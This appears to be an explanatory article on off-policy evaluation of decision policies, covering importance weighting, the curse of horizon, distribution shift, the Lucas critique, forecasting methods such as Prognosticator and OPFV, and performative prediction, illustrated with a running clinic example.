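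Confounding can distort an estimate even when the relevant facts are in the records. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated a computer-learned policy for prescribing anti-clotting drugs, using data from 44,894 Korean stroke patients. In one standard analysis, the policy showed a small gain over physicians (0.0101 on the study's outcome scale, p = 0.0002). But sicker patients tended to receive more intensive treatment and to end up more disabled, and the outcome score partly reflected how ill they had been at the start. After Rhee subtracted the part of the score predicted by patients' initial condition, the gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer significant (p = 0.29). This suggests that the first result was mostly an artefact, although Rhee presents the subtraction as a stress test rather than a way to remove confounding.

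**Stable distributions.** IPS and doubly robust estimates describe how the new policy would have performed when the records were made. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) stresses that these estimates forecast the policy's future value only if the cases and the outcomes of each action keep the same distribution. It proposes an estimator for future periods that uses recurring patterns such as seasons. If B's success rate fell to 45% next year, the new policy would succeed with 45.5% of patients and the old one with 49.5%, so the clinic would have been wrong to switch.

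The new policy must not change these distributions either. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) states this condition when it asks how a search advertising system would have performed under a different rule "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". In reality, advertisers would notice new prices and change their bids, so the paper recommends also tracking signs of user and advertiser satisfaction.

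### Sequences of decisions

Many policies make a series of decisions about the same case, as when a doctor adjusts a drug every day. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the weights multiply too:

w = Πₜ π(aₜ|xₜ) / μ(aₜ|xₜ).

Suppose the clinic chooses between A and B for each patient on ten successive days. The new policy would choose B every day for 35% of patients, while the logging policy does so for one in ten billion. That patient's record would have a weight of about 3.5 billion.

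Chen and colleagues show that if the steps are independent and alike, the average squared weight of a sequence is the one-step figure raised to the power of the number of steps. The clinic's one-step figure is 8.11, so the figure for ten steps is 8.11¹⁰, or about 1.2 billion. The clinic would need over a billion recorded sequences to learn as much as it would from one patient treated under the new policy. This problem, which *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named the "curse of horizon", is especially serious for AI agents that take hundreds of steps.

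The growth depends heavily on how far the new policy departs from the old one:

| New policy chooses B | Estimated value, one decision | Effective size of 1,000 one-decision records | Ten-decision sequences per effective record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 0.52 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 900 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 360 | 27,000 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 123 | 1.2 billion |

Long sequences of decisions are manageable when the new policy differs only slightly from the old one. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) belongs to a line of research that evaluates only policies close to the status quo. Evaluators have several partial remedies for bigger changes.

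*Per-decision weighting* uses the fact that a decision can't affect earlier outcomes. If the clinic measures an outcome each day, it can weight day three's outcome by only the first three decisions. With 1,000 sequences, the effective sample size is then 123 on day one, 15 on day two and 2 on day three. By day ten the method is no better than weighting whole sequences, and it doesn't help if the only outcome is whether the patient survives to the end.

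*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) proposes leaving "negligible states", where the choice of action makes little difference, out of the product. If only three of the ten daily choices mattered, the clinic would need about 530 sequences per effective record instead of 1.2 billion. The evaluator has to know which choices matter, and a wrong guess biases the estimate.

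*Marginalised weighting* replaces the history with the patient's current state. Suppose past treatment affects tomorrow's outcome only through today's blood pressure. The evaluator can then estimate how often each policy would lead to each blood pressure on each day, and weight that day's outcome by the ratio of these frequencies times the ratio for that day's action. If earlier treatment had no effect on later blood pressure, only the action ratio would remain, and the effective sample size would be 123 per 1,000 every day.

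Yin and Wang (2020), in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a version of this method attains the best possible mean squared error when there are finitely many states and actions. That error is of order H²/n for n sequences of H steps, so doubling the number of steps requires about four times as many sequences to keep the error the same. If the weights are multiplied instead, going from ten steps to twenty would square the 1.2 billion.

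This saving relies on the *Markov assumption* that the recorded state contains everything about the past that affects the future. If earlier doses damaged some patients' kidneys and the clinic recorded only blood pressure, the estimate could be badly wrong. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* reports that when states aren't fully observed, the variance of generic methods, including doubly robust ones, generally grows exponentially with the number of steps.

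Evaluators can also avoid weights by learning a model of the whole process. In *fitted Q-evaluation*, they start at the last step and fit a model of the final outcome. They then work back one step at a time to the first, fitting a model at each step of that step's outcome plus the predicted value of continuing under the new policy. This assumes the models are accurate in the situations the new policy would create, which may be rare in the records.

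Rhee used this method because weighting had failed after only two decisions, when the effective sample size was about 94 of the 44,894 patients (0.21%). Rhee also checked the common shortcut of reporting the values that a learning algorithm assigns to its own policy. These values were 5 to 131 times as high as the fitted Q-evaluation estimates. An algorithm that searches for high predicted values will tend to find actions whose value it has overestimated, so a separate evaluation seems essential.

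### Comparisons with live results

The best evidence about these methods comes from companies that made an estimate and then ran the policy. The estimates can be very accurate when the logging policy explores widely. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) used about 40 million visits to Yahoo's front page in which the site had picked the featured article at random from a pool of about 20. For a policy that ran live on other visitors over the same ten days, the estimated click rates were very close to the real ones every day. Even in this favourable case, a policy's choice matches the article shown on only about one visit in 20, so each estimate could use only about 2 million of the 40 million records.

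*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* reports a similar success at the search engine Bing. For five weeks, Bing randomly varied the threshold that an advert must pass to appear prominently, and recorded 22 million result pages. The estimated effects of lowering the threshold by 18% closely matched the results of a live test. That change was well within the range that Bing had tried.

Results are much weaker when the new policy makes choices that the old one rarely made. Gilotte and colleagues compared estimates with 39 live tests of recommendation systems at the advertising company Criteo. Uncapped weights made the estimates too noisy to support any decision, so they capped every weight at 100:

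| Method | Correlation with live change in clicks | Real improvements missed | Predicted improvements that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped weights | −0.15 | 64% | 28% |
| Capped and normalised | 0.24 | 33% | 47% |
| Capped and normalised separately for each context | 0.49 | 16% | 56% |

Simple capping fails because it shrinks the weight of the choices that the new system makes much more often than the old one. If those choices are good, the estimate undervalues the new system. Choosing a better cap would not have solved this. In one test Gilotte and colleagues examined, the noise was acceptable only with a cap below about 100, but guaranteeing a small bias required a cap above 10²³. Their best method is a large improvement, but nearly half of the gains it predicted did not appear.

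Gruson and colleagues compared 12 playlist recommenders at Spotify by how often users who saw a playlist went on to play it. With weights capped at 100, their estimates ranked one system first, at 3.17 times the baseline. In live use, it achieved 1.38 times the baseline and came fourth from bottom. The rank correlation between estimated and live results was 0.33. With normalised weights and a much higher cap, the correlation rose to 0.64, and the estimates put the two best systems in the top two places. The estimated gains were still far too high, at 2.59 times the baseline for the best system compared with 1.56 live. They found the better settings by checking the estimates against live results, which a company using the method for the first time would not have.

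These studies suggest that off-policy estimates are better for choosing what to test next than for predicting how well it will do. One reason is that when two policies are estimated from the same records, their errors largely cancel in the comparison. The clinic's estimate for a policy that gives B to 90% of patients has a margin of 8 points, and its estimate for one that gives B to 80% has a margin of 7, but the difference between the policies is 2 points with a margin of only 1. Konishi (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, finds that a live test can sometimes pick the wrong system more often than an offline comparison, because the live test uses separate groups of users and so lacks this cancellation. Shared records don't cancel every kind of error, though, and the 2-point difference would be wrong if doctors had given B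 to stronger patients.

### What the confidence intervals cover

An ordinary 95% confidence interval around one of these estimates accounts for chance variation in which cases arrived, which actions the logging policy took, and how those cases turned out. It does not account for the possibility that any of the four assumptions is false. The clinic's interval, about 60% to 76%, would be the same if doctors had favoured stronger patients, and it would then exclude the true value of 52%.

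Confidence intervals usually don't account for errors in the outcome model either. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) estimates how well a language model would do if it wrote N answers to each question and a scoring program picked one. In tests on school mathematics problems, the direct method's confidence intervals never contained the true value when the model of answer quality was imperfect.

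Even the sampling error can be far larger than the interval indicates. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 ten-day sequences. The estimate depends on a few records with enormous weights, which will almost certainly be missing from the data. In about six out of seven such datasets, plain IPS would put the new policy's success rate below 1%, whatever the true rate, with a narrow interval. The average weight would again reveal the problem, because it would usually be around 0.002 instead of 1.

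*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* gives an interval that reflects the uncertainty better. The evaluator drops every record whose weight exceeds a cap, computes an ordinary margin of error for the rest, and adds the full range of outcomes that the dropped part could have had. More records shrink the ordinary margin, but only a logging policy that explores more can shrink the added range much. For the clinic's one-day decision, a cap of 5 would remove all the B records and leave a range of 0.05 to 0.95 before any sampling error. The clinic would then know to give B to more patients before deciding, instead of collecting more records under the old policy.

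*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) recommends reporting several estimators, the effective sample size and simple clinical baselines alongside the interval. Zhao considers agreement between estimators a useful check, but says evaluators should still examine the assumptions the estimators share. Off-policy estimates also don't measure how a policy fits into daily work, including whether staff follow it. If the clinic's doctors overrode half of the new policy's B recommendations at random and gave A instead, 59% of patients would recover, even if the 68% estimate was exactly right for the policy as written.

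## What a change of regime does to an estimate

Suppose the clinic's 68% estimate for its new policy is exactly right for the year of the records, but B's success rate then falls from 70% to 40%, while A's stays at 50%:

| | Year of the records | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| B's success rate | 70% | 40% |
| Old policy (B for 10% of patients) | 52% | 49% |
| New policy (B for 90% of patients) | 68% | 41% |

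The new policy was 16 points better than the old one and is now 8 points worse. The gap between the policies is 0.8 times the gap between B's success rate and A's, so the new policy is better only while B works better than A.

If the clinic keeps its old policy, it could easily miss the change. Its overall success rate falls by 3 points, and with 1,000 patients a year, chance alone can produce a difference of about 4 points between two years. The fall is obvious only among the 100 patients who get B, of whom 40 recover instead of 70.

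### What can shift

The value of a policy depends on which cases arrive, p(x), and on how outcomes follow from facts and actions, p(y|x, a). Researchers distinguish three kinds of shift by what changes and what stays fixed:

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which cases arrive, p(x) | Outcomes for a given case and action, p(y\|x, a) |
| Label shift | How often each outcome occurs, p(y) | What cases with a given outcome look like, p(x\|y) |
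| Concept shift | Outcomes for a given case and action, p(y\|x, a) | Possibly everything else |

Covariate shift alone could explain B's fall. Suppose B cures 80% of patients under 65 and 30% of older ones, and 80% of last year's patients were under 65. B's overall cure rate is then 70%. If only 20% of next year's patients are under 65, the overall rate drops to 40%, even though B works as well as before in each age group.

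The clinic can correct for this once it knows the ages of the new patients. It gives each older patient's record four times its former weight and each younger patient's record a quarter of its former weight. If A cures half of each age group, the clinic would also find that giving B only to the under-65s cures 56% of patients, more than either policy. As Shimizu and colleagues point out, this kind of correction needs facts about the new cases, and the old records must include every kind of case that will arrive. *Dynamic TMoE* (2026) assumes covariate shift to prove a limit on the error of its proposed method for forecasting time series.

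Label shift is a natural assumption when the outcome causes the recorded facts, as a disease causes symptoms. Suppose a test correctly classifies 90% of people with an infection and 90% of those without it. If the share of people infected falls from 10% to 1%, the test remains 90% accurate, but the share of its positive results that are correct falls from 50% to about 8%.

With concept shift, the same kinds of patients get the same treatment but fare differently, perhaps because the bacteria have become resistant to B. The clinic needs new outcomes from B to detect this, because counting next year's patients by age would not reveal it.

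The kind of shift also depends on what the clinic records. If it doesn't record age, an older patient population will look like concept shift, because patients with identical records will do worse on B than before.

### The pace and cause of change

When change is gradual, recent records are the most relevant, but using only those leaves less data for the estimate. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) describes this trade-off for estimating the current probabilities of k possible results. If the distribution moves by at most Δ per record, the best achievable error is of order (kΔ)^(1/3), and achieving it takes on the order of (k/Δ²)^(1/3) recent records. The distribution must therefore change eight times more slowly for this error to halve. A longer history does not reduce the error if the rate of change stays the same, although it would eventually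 remove the error in a stable environment.

When change recurs, older records can be more useful than recent ones. Records from last winter, for example, may be a better guide to next winter than records from last month. No earlier records cover an unprecedented change. Testing an investment strategy over several market periods, for instance, covers only the regimes that occurred in those periods.

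The cause matters because it determines whether the change would happen under both policies. A new strain arriving from abroad would affect the clinic whichever policy it used. But if heavy use of B breeds resistance, B's success rate might fall to 40% under the new policy and not under the old one. The old policy would then continue to succeed with 52% of patients, and switching would lower the clinic's success rate by 11 points instead of 8. Shimizu and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this second kind "active non-stationarity". Predictions can also change outcomes when people respond to them.

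### How far a shift can move the average

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is, in the informal definition of *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For two distributions P and Q over a list of possible results z, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|.

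If the loss is always between 0 and 1, then

|average loss under Q − average loss under P| ≤ TV(P, Q).

In the worst case, every outcome that became more likely has a loss of 1 and every outcome that became less likely has a loss of 0. The average loss then rises by the total probability that moved, which is the total variation distance. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) gives the version of this result for classification errors and credits it to Ben-David and colleagues.

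For the clinic, each result is a treatment and its outcome. Under the new policy, successes with B fall from 63% of all patients to 36%, and failures with B rise from 27% to 54%. The distance is 0.27, which equals the drop in the policy's value. Under the old policy, the same change in B gives a distance of only 0.03. The clinic could be sure that its ranking would hold only if the two distances added to less than 0.16, the new policy's original lead.

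The bound grows in proportion to the range of possible losses. The lender's results on a loan span 5,000 dollars, so a distance of 0.05 could change average profit by as much as 250 dollars per applicant, more than the 180-dollar difference between System A and System B.

The bound is often far too pessimistic. When the share of patients under 65 falls from 80% to 20%, the total variation distance between the two age distributions is 0.6, but giving everyone A still cures half of patients. If the recorded facts include the date, past and future cases never match, so the distance is 1 and the bound is useless. According to *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), total variation tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from limited samples.

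That survey also describes a less pessimistic measure from Ben-David and colleagues. It considers only how much the rate of disagreement between two models of a given class can differ between the two sets of cases. Evaluators can estimate this without outcomes for the new cases. However, the resulting bound also includes the lowest combined error that any single model in the class could achieve on both sets. That term depends on the new outcomes, so evaluators can't use the measure to detect that a drug has stopped working.

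### Why past records cannot supply the distance

Two clinics could have identical records even though B will keep working at one next year and fail at the other. For the new policy, the distance between the two years would be 0 at the first clinic and 0.27 at the second, but any calculation based on the records alone would give the same answer for both.

Even past drift can be hard to measure. Mazzetto notes that the size of the drift cannot be estimated when there is only one observation from each moment's distribution. Earlier methods mostly had to assume a limit on the drift. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) presents a method that doesn't need this assumption and is essentially as accurate as one given the drift in advance.

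Mazzetto's version starts with the most recent record and repeatedly doubles the number of records it uses. It stops when the estimate from the longer history differs from the estimate from a shorter one by more than sampling error would explain. This finds a good amount of history for estimating the present distribution, but a forecast also needs some link between the present and the future.

*Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* (2018) splits the gap between past data and the next period into two parts. The first, between the whole history and the most recent observations, can be estimated. The method assumes that the second, between those recent observations and the next period, is small. The paper shows that learning in this setting requires that assumption. A clinic that forecasts from its records must make a similar assumption, and it would be better to state it openly,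 for example as "B will continue to work better than A".

### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem when they used models of the whole economy to compare government policies. In the past, high inflation had often accompanied low unemployment, and the leading models implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting more inflation. The economist Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such simulations could not show what would actually happen. His argument, now known as the Lucas critique, has three premises:

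1. The equations in these models summarise how people and firms make decisions, such as how much to spend or invest.
2. Those decisions depend on what people expect about future prices, incomes and taxes.
3. A change of policy changes what it makes sense to expect.

A new policy will therefore change the equations themselves, so a relationship fitted under one policy may fail under another, even if economists measured it perfectly.

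The standard approach predicted the economy's next state from its present state y, the policy settings x and fixed parameters θ. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the government's rule for choosing x. Changing the rule then affects the economy through both the settings and people's responses to the rule.

For example, firms in Lucas's model produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they partly mistake general inflation for higher demand for their own goods. Suppose firms expect 2% inflation, and output is half a percent above trend in years when inflation reaches 3%. An economist would find a reliable relationship between inflation and output. But if the government aims for 3% every year, firms will come to expect 3%, and output will return to its trend.

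Lucas also worked through a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. An influential study by Hall and Jorgenson had treated such credits as permanent. A temporary credit gives firms a reason to buy before it ends, so it should have a larger immediate effect. In Lucas's model, the effect of switching the credit on, relative to that of a permanent credit, is

[1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)] / (r + δ).

Here r is the cost of capital and δ is the rate at which equipment wears out. If the credit is off this year, it has probability q of being on next year; if it is on, it has probability p of staying on. Lucas set r at 0.14 and δ at 0.15. For a credit that lasts one year and returns after an average of five years, p is 0 and q is 0.2, which makes the effect about 4.5 times as large. The multiple approaches seven for a credit that is frequent but always brief. Lucas expected the 4.5 figure to be somewhat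 smaller in a model that gave firms more time to adjust.

He accepted that the models forecast well. Forecasters often re-estimated their equations and corrected them for recent errors, which let them follow slow changes while policy stayed much the same. He concluded that success at short-term forecasting was no evidence that a model could compare policies. Similarly, a model that predicts the clinic's recoveries accurately under the old policy could be badly wrong about the new one if heavier use of B leads to resistance.

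The Lucas critique shows that fitted relationships can fail when the regime changes, but the size of the failure depends on how strongly people respond. The failure may be too small to matter, and Lucas thought that people would usually adapt slowly. An evaluator therefore needs evidence about how people respond, as well as the general argument that they might.

### Structural models and their limits

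Lucas's remedy was to model the reasons for people's behaviour. A *structural model* represents preferences and technology, which policy supposedly doesn't change, and uses them to predict how people would respond to a new rule. Lucas thought this could work when the government announces a rule and people understand it. If the government instead changes policy through a series of unexplained decisions, he saw no reliable way to predict how people would respond.

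The supposedly stable parts of a model may change too. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2007), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, fitted a structural model to 184 quarters of American data, allowed its parameters to vary over time, and found strong evidence that they did. For example, the pricing parameters implied that firms adjusted their prices more often when inflation was high. A government that held these parameters fixed while simulating a much higher inflation rate could therefore be misled. They warn that their estimates are fairly imprecise and that their method might mistake changes in the size of economic shocks for changes in the parameters. Hurtado, in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, also reports drift in most parameters of such a model, including capital's share in production and how much labour people supply at a given wage.

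These results may mean that preferences and technology really changed, or that the models described them badly. Either way, calling a parameter structural does not make it safe to use under every policy. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez quote the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who wrote in 1962 that structure is relative to "the domain of modifications anticipated". A parameter might be stable enough for comparing small changes in interest rates but not for comparing 2% inflation with 20%.

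In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman discusses a deeper objection, that Lucas's critique also applies to his own remedy. For example, people who know that governments change their rules will already be allowing for such changes. Grossman proposes also modelling how governments choose policies.

In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) show how to estimate the effects of a new policy rule without a complete structural model. They start from the measured effects of past policy surprises, including news about future policy, and combine several surprises at a single date so that the expected path of interest rates matches the path under the new rule. In this calculation, people expect the new policy from the start, as they would if the government had announced it. With two kinds of surprise,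 they closely approximated several alternative interest-rate rules, though not a fixed interest rate.

Their result assumes that effects are proportional to the size of the surprise, and that the policy rule affects people only through the path they expect interest rates to take. They consider the method less suitable for changes that alter the economy's long-run state, such as a new inflation target. So it also works best for policies fairly close to those already tried.

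### Extrapolating a policy's past values

*Future off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform after the records end. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method for this called Prognosticator. It uses weighted records to estimate how the new policy would have performed in each past period, fits a curve to those estimates, and extends the curve into the future.

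Suppose B's success rate had been falling steadily during the recorded year, instead of staying at 70%:

| Quarter | B's success rate | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 52% | 68% |
| 2 | 65% | 51.5% | 63.5% |
| 3 | 60% | 51% | 59% |
| 4 | 55% | 50.5% | 54.5% |
| 7, if the trend continues | 40% | 49% | 41% |

The new policy is better in every recorded quarter, and pooling the year's records would put it 10 points ahead. Extending the two straight lines reverses the ranking by quarter 7.

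The forecast for quarter 7 is a weighted sum of the four quarterly estimates, with weights of −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6. The first weight is negative, so a better result in the first quarter lowers the forecast by making the decline look steeper. Chandak and colleagues point out that methods with only positive weights can't follow a trend in this way.

These weights also magnify errors. If the clinic has 250 records per quarter, each of its estimates for the new policy has a margin of error of about 17 points. The forecast of 41% has a margin of about 36 points, even if the decline is linear. The clinic would have good reason to doubt the new policy but could not be confident that the ranking will reverse.

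Chandak and colleagues tested how well the method found good policies in simulations of insulin dosing, product recommendations and a moving target. As the environment changed faster, it held up better than two methods that adapted to past data without forecasting. The tests favoured the method because the changes followed regular patterns. The method assumes that change comes from outside causes and that no policy's performance jumps suddenly. If the environment can change arbitrarily, the researchers see "little hope" of finding a good future policy.

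Shimizu and colleagues nevertheless classify Prognosticator as a method for abrupt change, because it can treat each period as having its own distribution. Past periods may be easy to estimate separately even when the changes between them are sudden, but a smooth curve through those estimates could still give a poor forecast.

### Matching the future to similar times

Shimizu and colleagues propose an alternative for recurring change, the Off-Policy Estimator for the Future Value (OPFV). The evaluator chooses a *time feature* φ(t), such as the season or the day of the week, and gives extra weight to past records that share this feature with the future date.

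Suppose B cures 40% of patients in winter and 80% during the rest of the year. If patients arrive evenly, its average cure rate is 70%, as in the original records. To forecast next winter, the clinic can ignore records from other seasons and give each winter record four times its usual weight. The estimated cure rate is then 41% for the new policy and 49% for the old one, whereas the usual weighting would give 68% and 52%.

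The full estimator also uses a model f̂(x, t, a) that predicts the outcome of action a at time t. With t′ for the future date,

V̂(π, t′) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ mᵢ wᵢ (yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ, tᵢ, aᵢ)) + Σₐ π(a|xᵢ, t′) f̂(xᵢ, t′, a) ].

The action weight wᵢ is the same as in ordinary weighting, except that it uses the new policy's probabilities at the future date. The factor mᵢ is zero if record i's time feature differs from the future date's. Otherwise, it is one divided by the share of records with the matching feature, which is 4 for the winter records. Apart from mᵢ and the model's use of time, this is the doubly robust estimator.

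The method divides the expected outcome q into a part that depends on the time feature and a remainder:

q(x, t, a) = g(x, φ(t), a) + h(x, t, a).

This division is always possible, so it is not an assumption about the world. The method works well when h changes little between matching dates, or when the model predicts how it changes. Shimizu and colleagues make this precise with a formula for the average error:

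bias = E[ m × (Δq − Δf̂) ],

where Δq = q(x, t, a) − q(x, t′, a) is the true difference between a past date and the future one, and Δf̂ is the difference that the model predicts. The average is over past cases and times, with actions chosen by the new policy. The model can be wrong about the level of success without causing bias, as long as it is right about the change.

If B's winter success rate falls from 40% to 30% next year, an estimate without a model will be 9 points too high, because the new policy gives B to 90% of patients. A model that predicts a fall of 6 points would reduce the error to 3.6 points. The formula doesn't account for changes in which patients arrive, so there could be further error if next winter's patients are older than last winter's.

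Matching by week instead of season would leave the clinic with about 19 records, only two of them for patients who got B, so the estimate would probably be less biased but much noisier. Shimizu and colleagues choose among candidate time features by estimating each one's squared bias and variance and picking the one with the lowest sum. They estimate a feature's bias by comparing its result with that of the finest feature, so the choice depends on the finest feature being nearly unbiased.

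The first test of OPFV was a simulation with eight seasons, using records from one year to forecast the next. OPFV followed the seasonal changes closely, while Prognosticator sometimes failed badly. When the seasons had little effect on the simulated outcomes (a weight of 0.2 or less), all the methods performed similarly.

The evidence from real data is weaker. Shimizu and colleagues used a month of records from the Chinese video app Kuaishou to learn recommendation policies for the following month. They measured each policy's value by watch time divided by video length. Over ten runs, the policies learned with OPFV averaged 1.67, compared with 1.39 for Prognosticator and 1.48 for an ordinary model of outcomes.

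OPFV's 0.19 advantage over the ordinary model could easily be chance, because results varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations of 0.63 for OPFV and 0.31 for the ordinary model. Nobody ran the policies on live users, so their values are off-policy estimates from the second month's records. The test gives some support to using OPFV to choose policies, but does not show how accurately it forecasts their value.

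### When the future has no counterpart

OPFV requires some past records to share the future date's time feature. Shimizu and colleagues note that evaluators can always ensure this because they choose the feature. But records that share the feature may still come from a different regime. If resistance to B appears for the first time next year, no past records will have the feature "resistant strain present". Plenty will have the feature "winter", but they all date from when B could still kill the bacteria.

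In the original example, where B's success rate falls from 70% to 40% for the first time, OPFV without a model of the change would estimate 68% for the new policy when the true value is 41%. That bias of 27 points is the same as for ordinary weighting. Prognosticator would do no better, since B's past results would show no decline to extrapolate. A good enough model f̂ could in principle predict the fall, but not if the clinic fits it only to records from before the resistance appeared.

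Stuart Armstrong's *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* offers an informal check for forecasts that extend a pattern without explaining it. A forecast fails if a plausible change in the world could alter the outcome but not its inputs, or its inputs but not the outcome. The clinic's forecast fails because a resistant strain could arrive next month and alter the outcome without changing last year's records.

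Armstrong finds that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing performance, passes the test more easily because it has already survived large changes in technology and how people use computers. He acknowledges that the test is subjective. Almost any forecast would fail if evaluators could imagine an asteroid strike, so LessWrong's *counterfactual resiliency* entry limits the test to likely alternatives. The test does not measure how probable those alternatives are, but it can help an evaluator decide what to monitor.

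The clinic could use records from hospitals where the resistant strain has already arrived, but it would have to assume that B would fail in the same way for its own patients. It could also keep assigning B at random to some patients and check their results separately. With 50 such patients, a success rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. That would be enough to show that B no longer cures 70% of patients, but not that it has become worse than A.

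## When a prediction changes what it predicts

Predictions can change the conditions they work in, just as the clinic's heavy use of B might breed resistance to it. Suppose a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk. The higher repayments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce the term in its title, which means prediction whose use changes the distribution of what it predicts.

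The word "performative" in "performative prediction" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I apologise" carries out an action instead of describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

### The distribution map

An ordinary test assumes one fixed distribution of cases. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a *distribution map*, D, which gives the distribution of cases and outcomes that would follow from deploying each possible model. If θ stands for a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions), D(θ) is the distribution that this model produces. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on its own data:

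PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Z is a case with its outcome, and ℓ is the loss. The parameters appear twice, because changing them alters both the predictions and the data that the predictions have to match. This leads to two different ideas of a good model:

- A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all.
- A *performatively stable* model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it produces itself, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

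"The model's accuracy" has at least two meanings: accuracy on data from before deployment, and accuracy on data the model helps to produce once deployed. A vendor can measure only the first before a sale. A replacement model has a similar problem because its held-out test normally uses data that the old model helped to produce.

### A coin that responds to forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate these ideas with a biased coin. Each coin has a label X, which is +1 or −1. If nobody makes a prediction, coins labelled +1 land heads 70% of the time and coins labelled −1 land heads 30% of the time, so the base effect μ is 0.2. A model predicts that the probability of heads is 0.5 + θX, and the prediction then shifts the true probability:

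P(heads) = 0.5 + μX + εθX.

The performative strength, ε, is the fraction of the prediction's distance from 50% that carries over to the coin. If ε is 0.2, a prediction of 70% raises the true probability from 70% to 74%. The model's average squared error is

before deployment: 0.25 − 2μθ + θ²

after deployment: 0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

Ordinary training gives θ = μ. The stable value is μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε).

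| Model | θ | Error in a test before deployment | Error after deployment | Lowest error any model could have on the same new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.210 | 0.194 | 0.192 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 0.228 | 0.183 | 0.179 |

The test before deployment ranks the three models in the reverse order of their accuracy in use, so a buyer who chose the model with the lowest test error would get the one with the highest error in use.

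The optimal model is overconfident. For coins labelled +1, it predicts an 83% chance of heads when the true chance is 77%. Its exaggeration pushes the coins' chances of heads further from 50%, which makes them easier to predict and reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. A developer who tried to fix the overconfidence by retraining on the new data would get θ = 0.27. The error on those data would fall from 0.183 to 0.179, but it would rise to 0.186 after the retrained model was deployed.

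If ε is −0.2, predictions push the coins towards 50% instead. The ordinary model's error is then 0.226 after deployment, though the earlier test would still have given 0.210. The share of correct guesses also changes. Someone who always guesses the likelier side is right 70% of the time before deployment, and afterwards 74% of the time if ε is 0.2 or 66% if it is −0.2. We can't tell which from data collected before deployment. Even if accuracy rises, the predictions may not have done any good, since a harmful prediction can also make itself come true.

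### When retraining settles down

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining on the latest records. This works well for the coin with ε = 0.2. Successive values of θ are 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, each one-fifth as far from the stable value of 0.25 as the one before.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three conditions:

- The loss is *strongly convex*: it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ as the parameters move away from their best value.
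- The loss is *smooth*: its gradient, which tells training how to adjust the parameters, changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.
- The distribution map has a *sensitivity* of at most ε, with ε < γ/β. Sensitivity is how far the data move for each unit of change in the parameters. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by the smallest average distance over which probability has to shift to turn one distribution into the other.

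If the deployed parameters change by a distance d, the data move by at most εd. Smoothness limits the resulting change in the gradient to βεd, and strong convexity limits the change in the best parameters to βεd/γ. When ε is below γ/β, the last bound is less than d, so each round of retraining brings the model closer to a unique stable point.

Retraining can fail if any of these conditions is missing. Without strong convexity, it can fail no matter how weak the performative effects are. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) shows that γ/β is also the exact threshold for gradient descent, which adjusts the model in small steps instead of fully refitting it.

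A navigation app that predicts the probability of a jam on a short cut can illustrate one counterexample in Perdomo and colleagues' paper. If the app predicts 50% or more, drivers stay away and the road is clear. If it predicts less, they all take the short cut and it jams. An app retrained each night on that day's traffic would alternate between predicting 0% and 100%, and would be completely wrong every day, with a squared error of 1. Always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.25, the lowest possible. But no prediction is stable under retraining. Even at 50%, the road is always clear, so retraining would move the prediction to 0%.

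The app fails because drivers' behaviour changes abruptly at a threshold, and many institutions also use thresholds to act on predictions. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite evidence from Wisconsin's public schools, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. Students' actual chance of graduating jumps at that cut-off.

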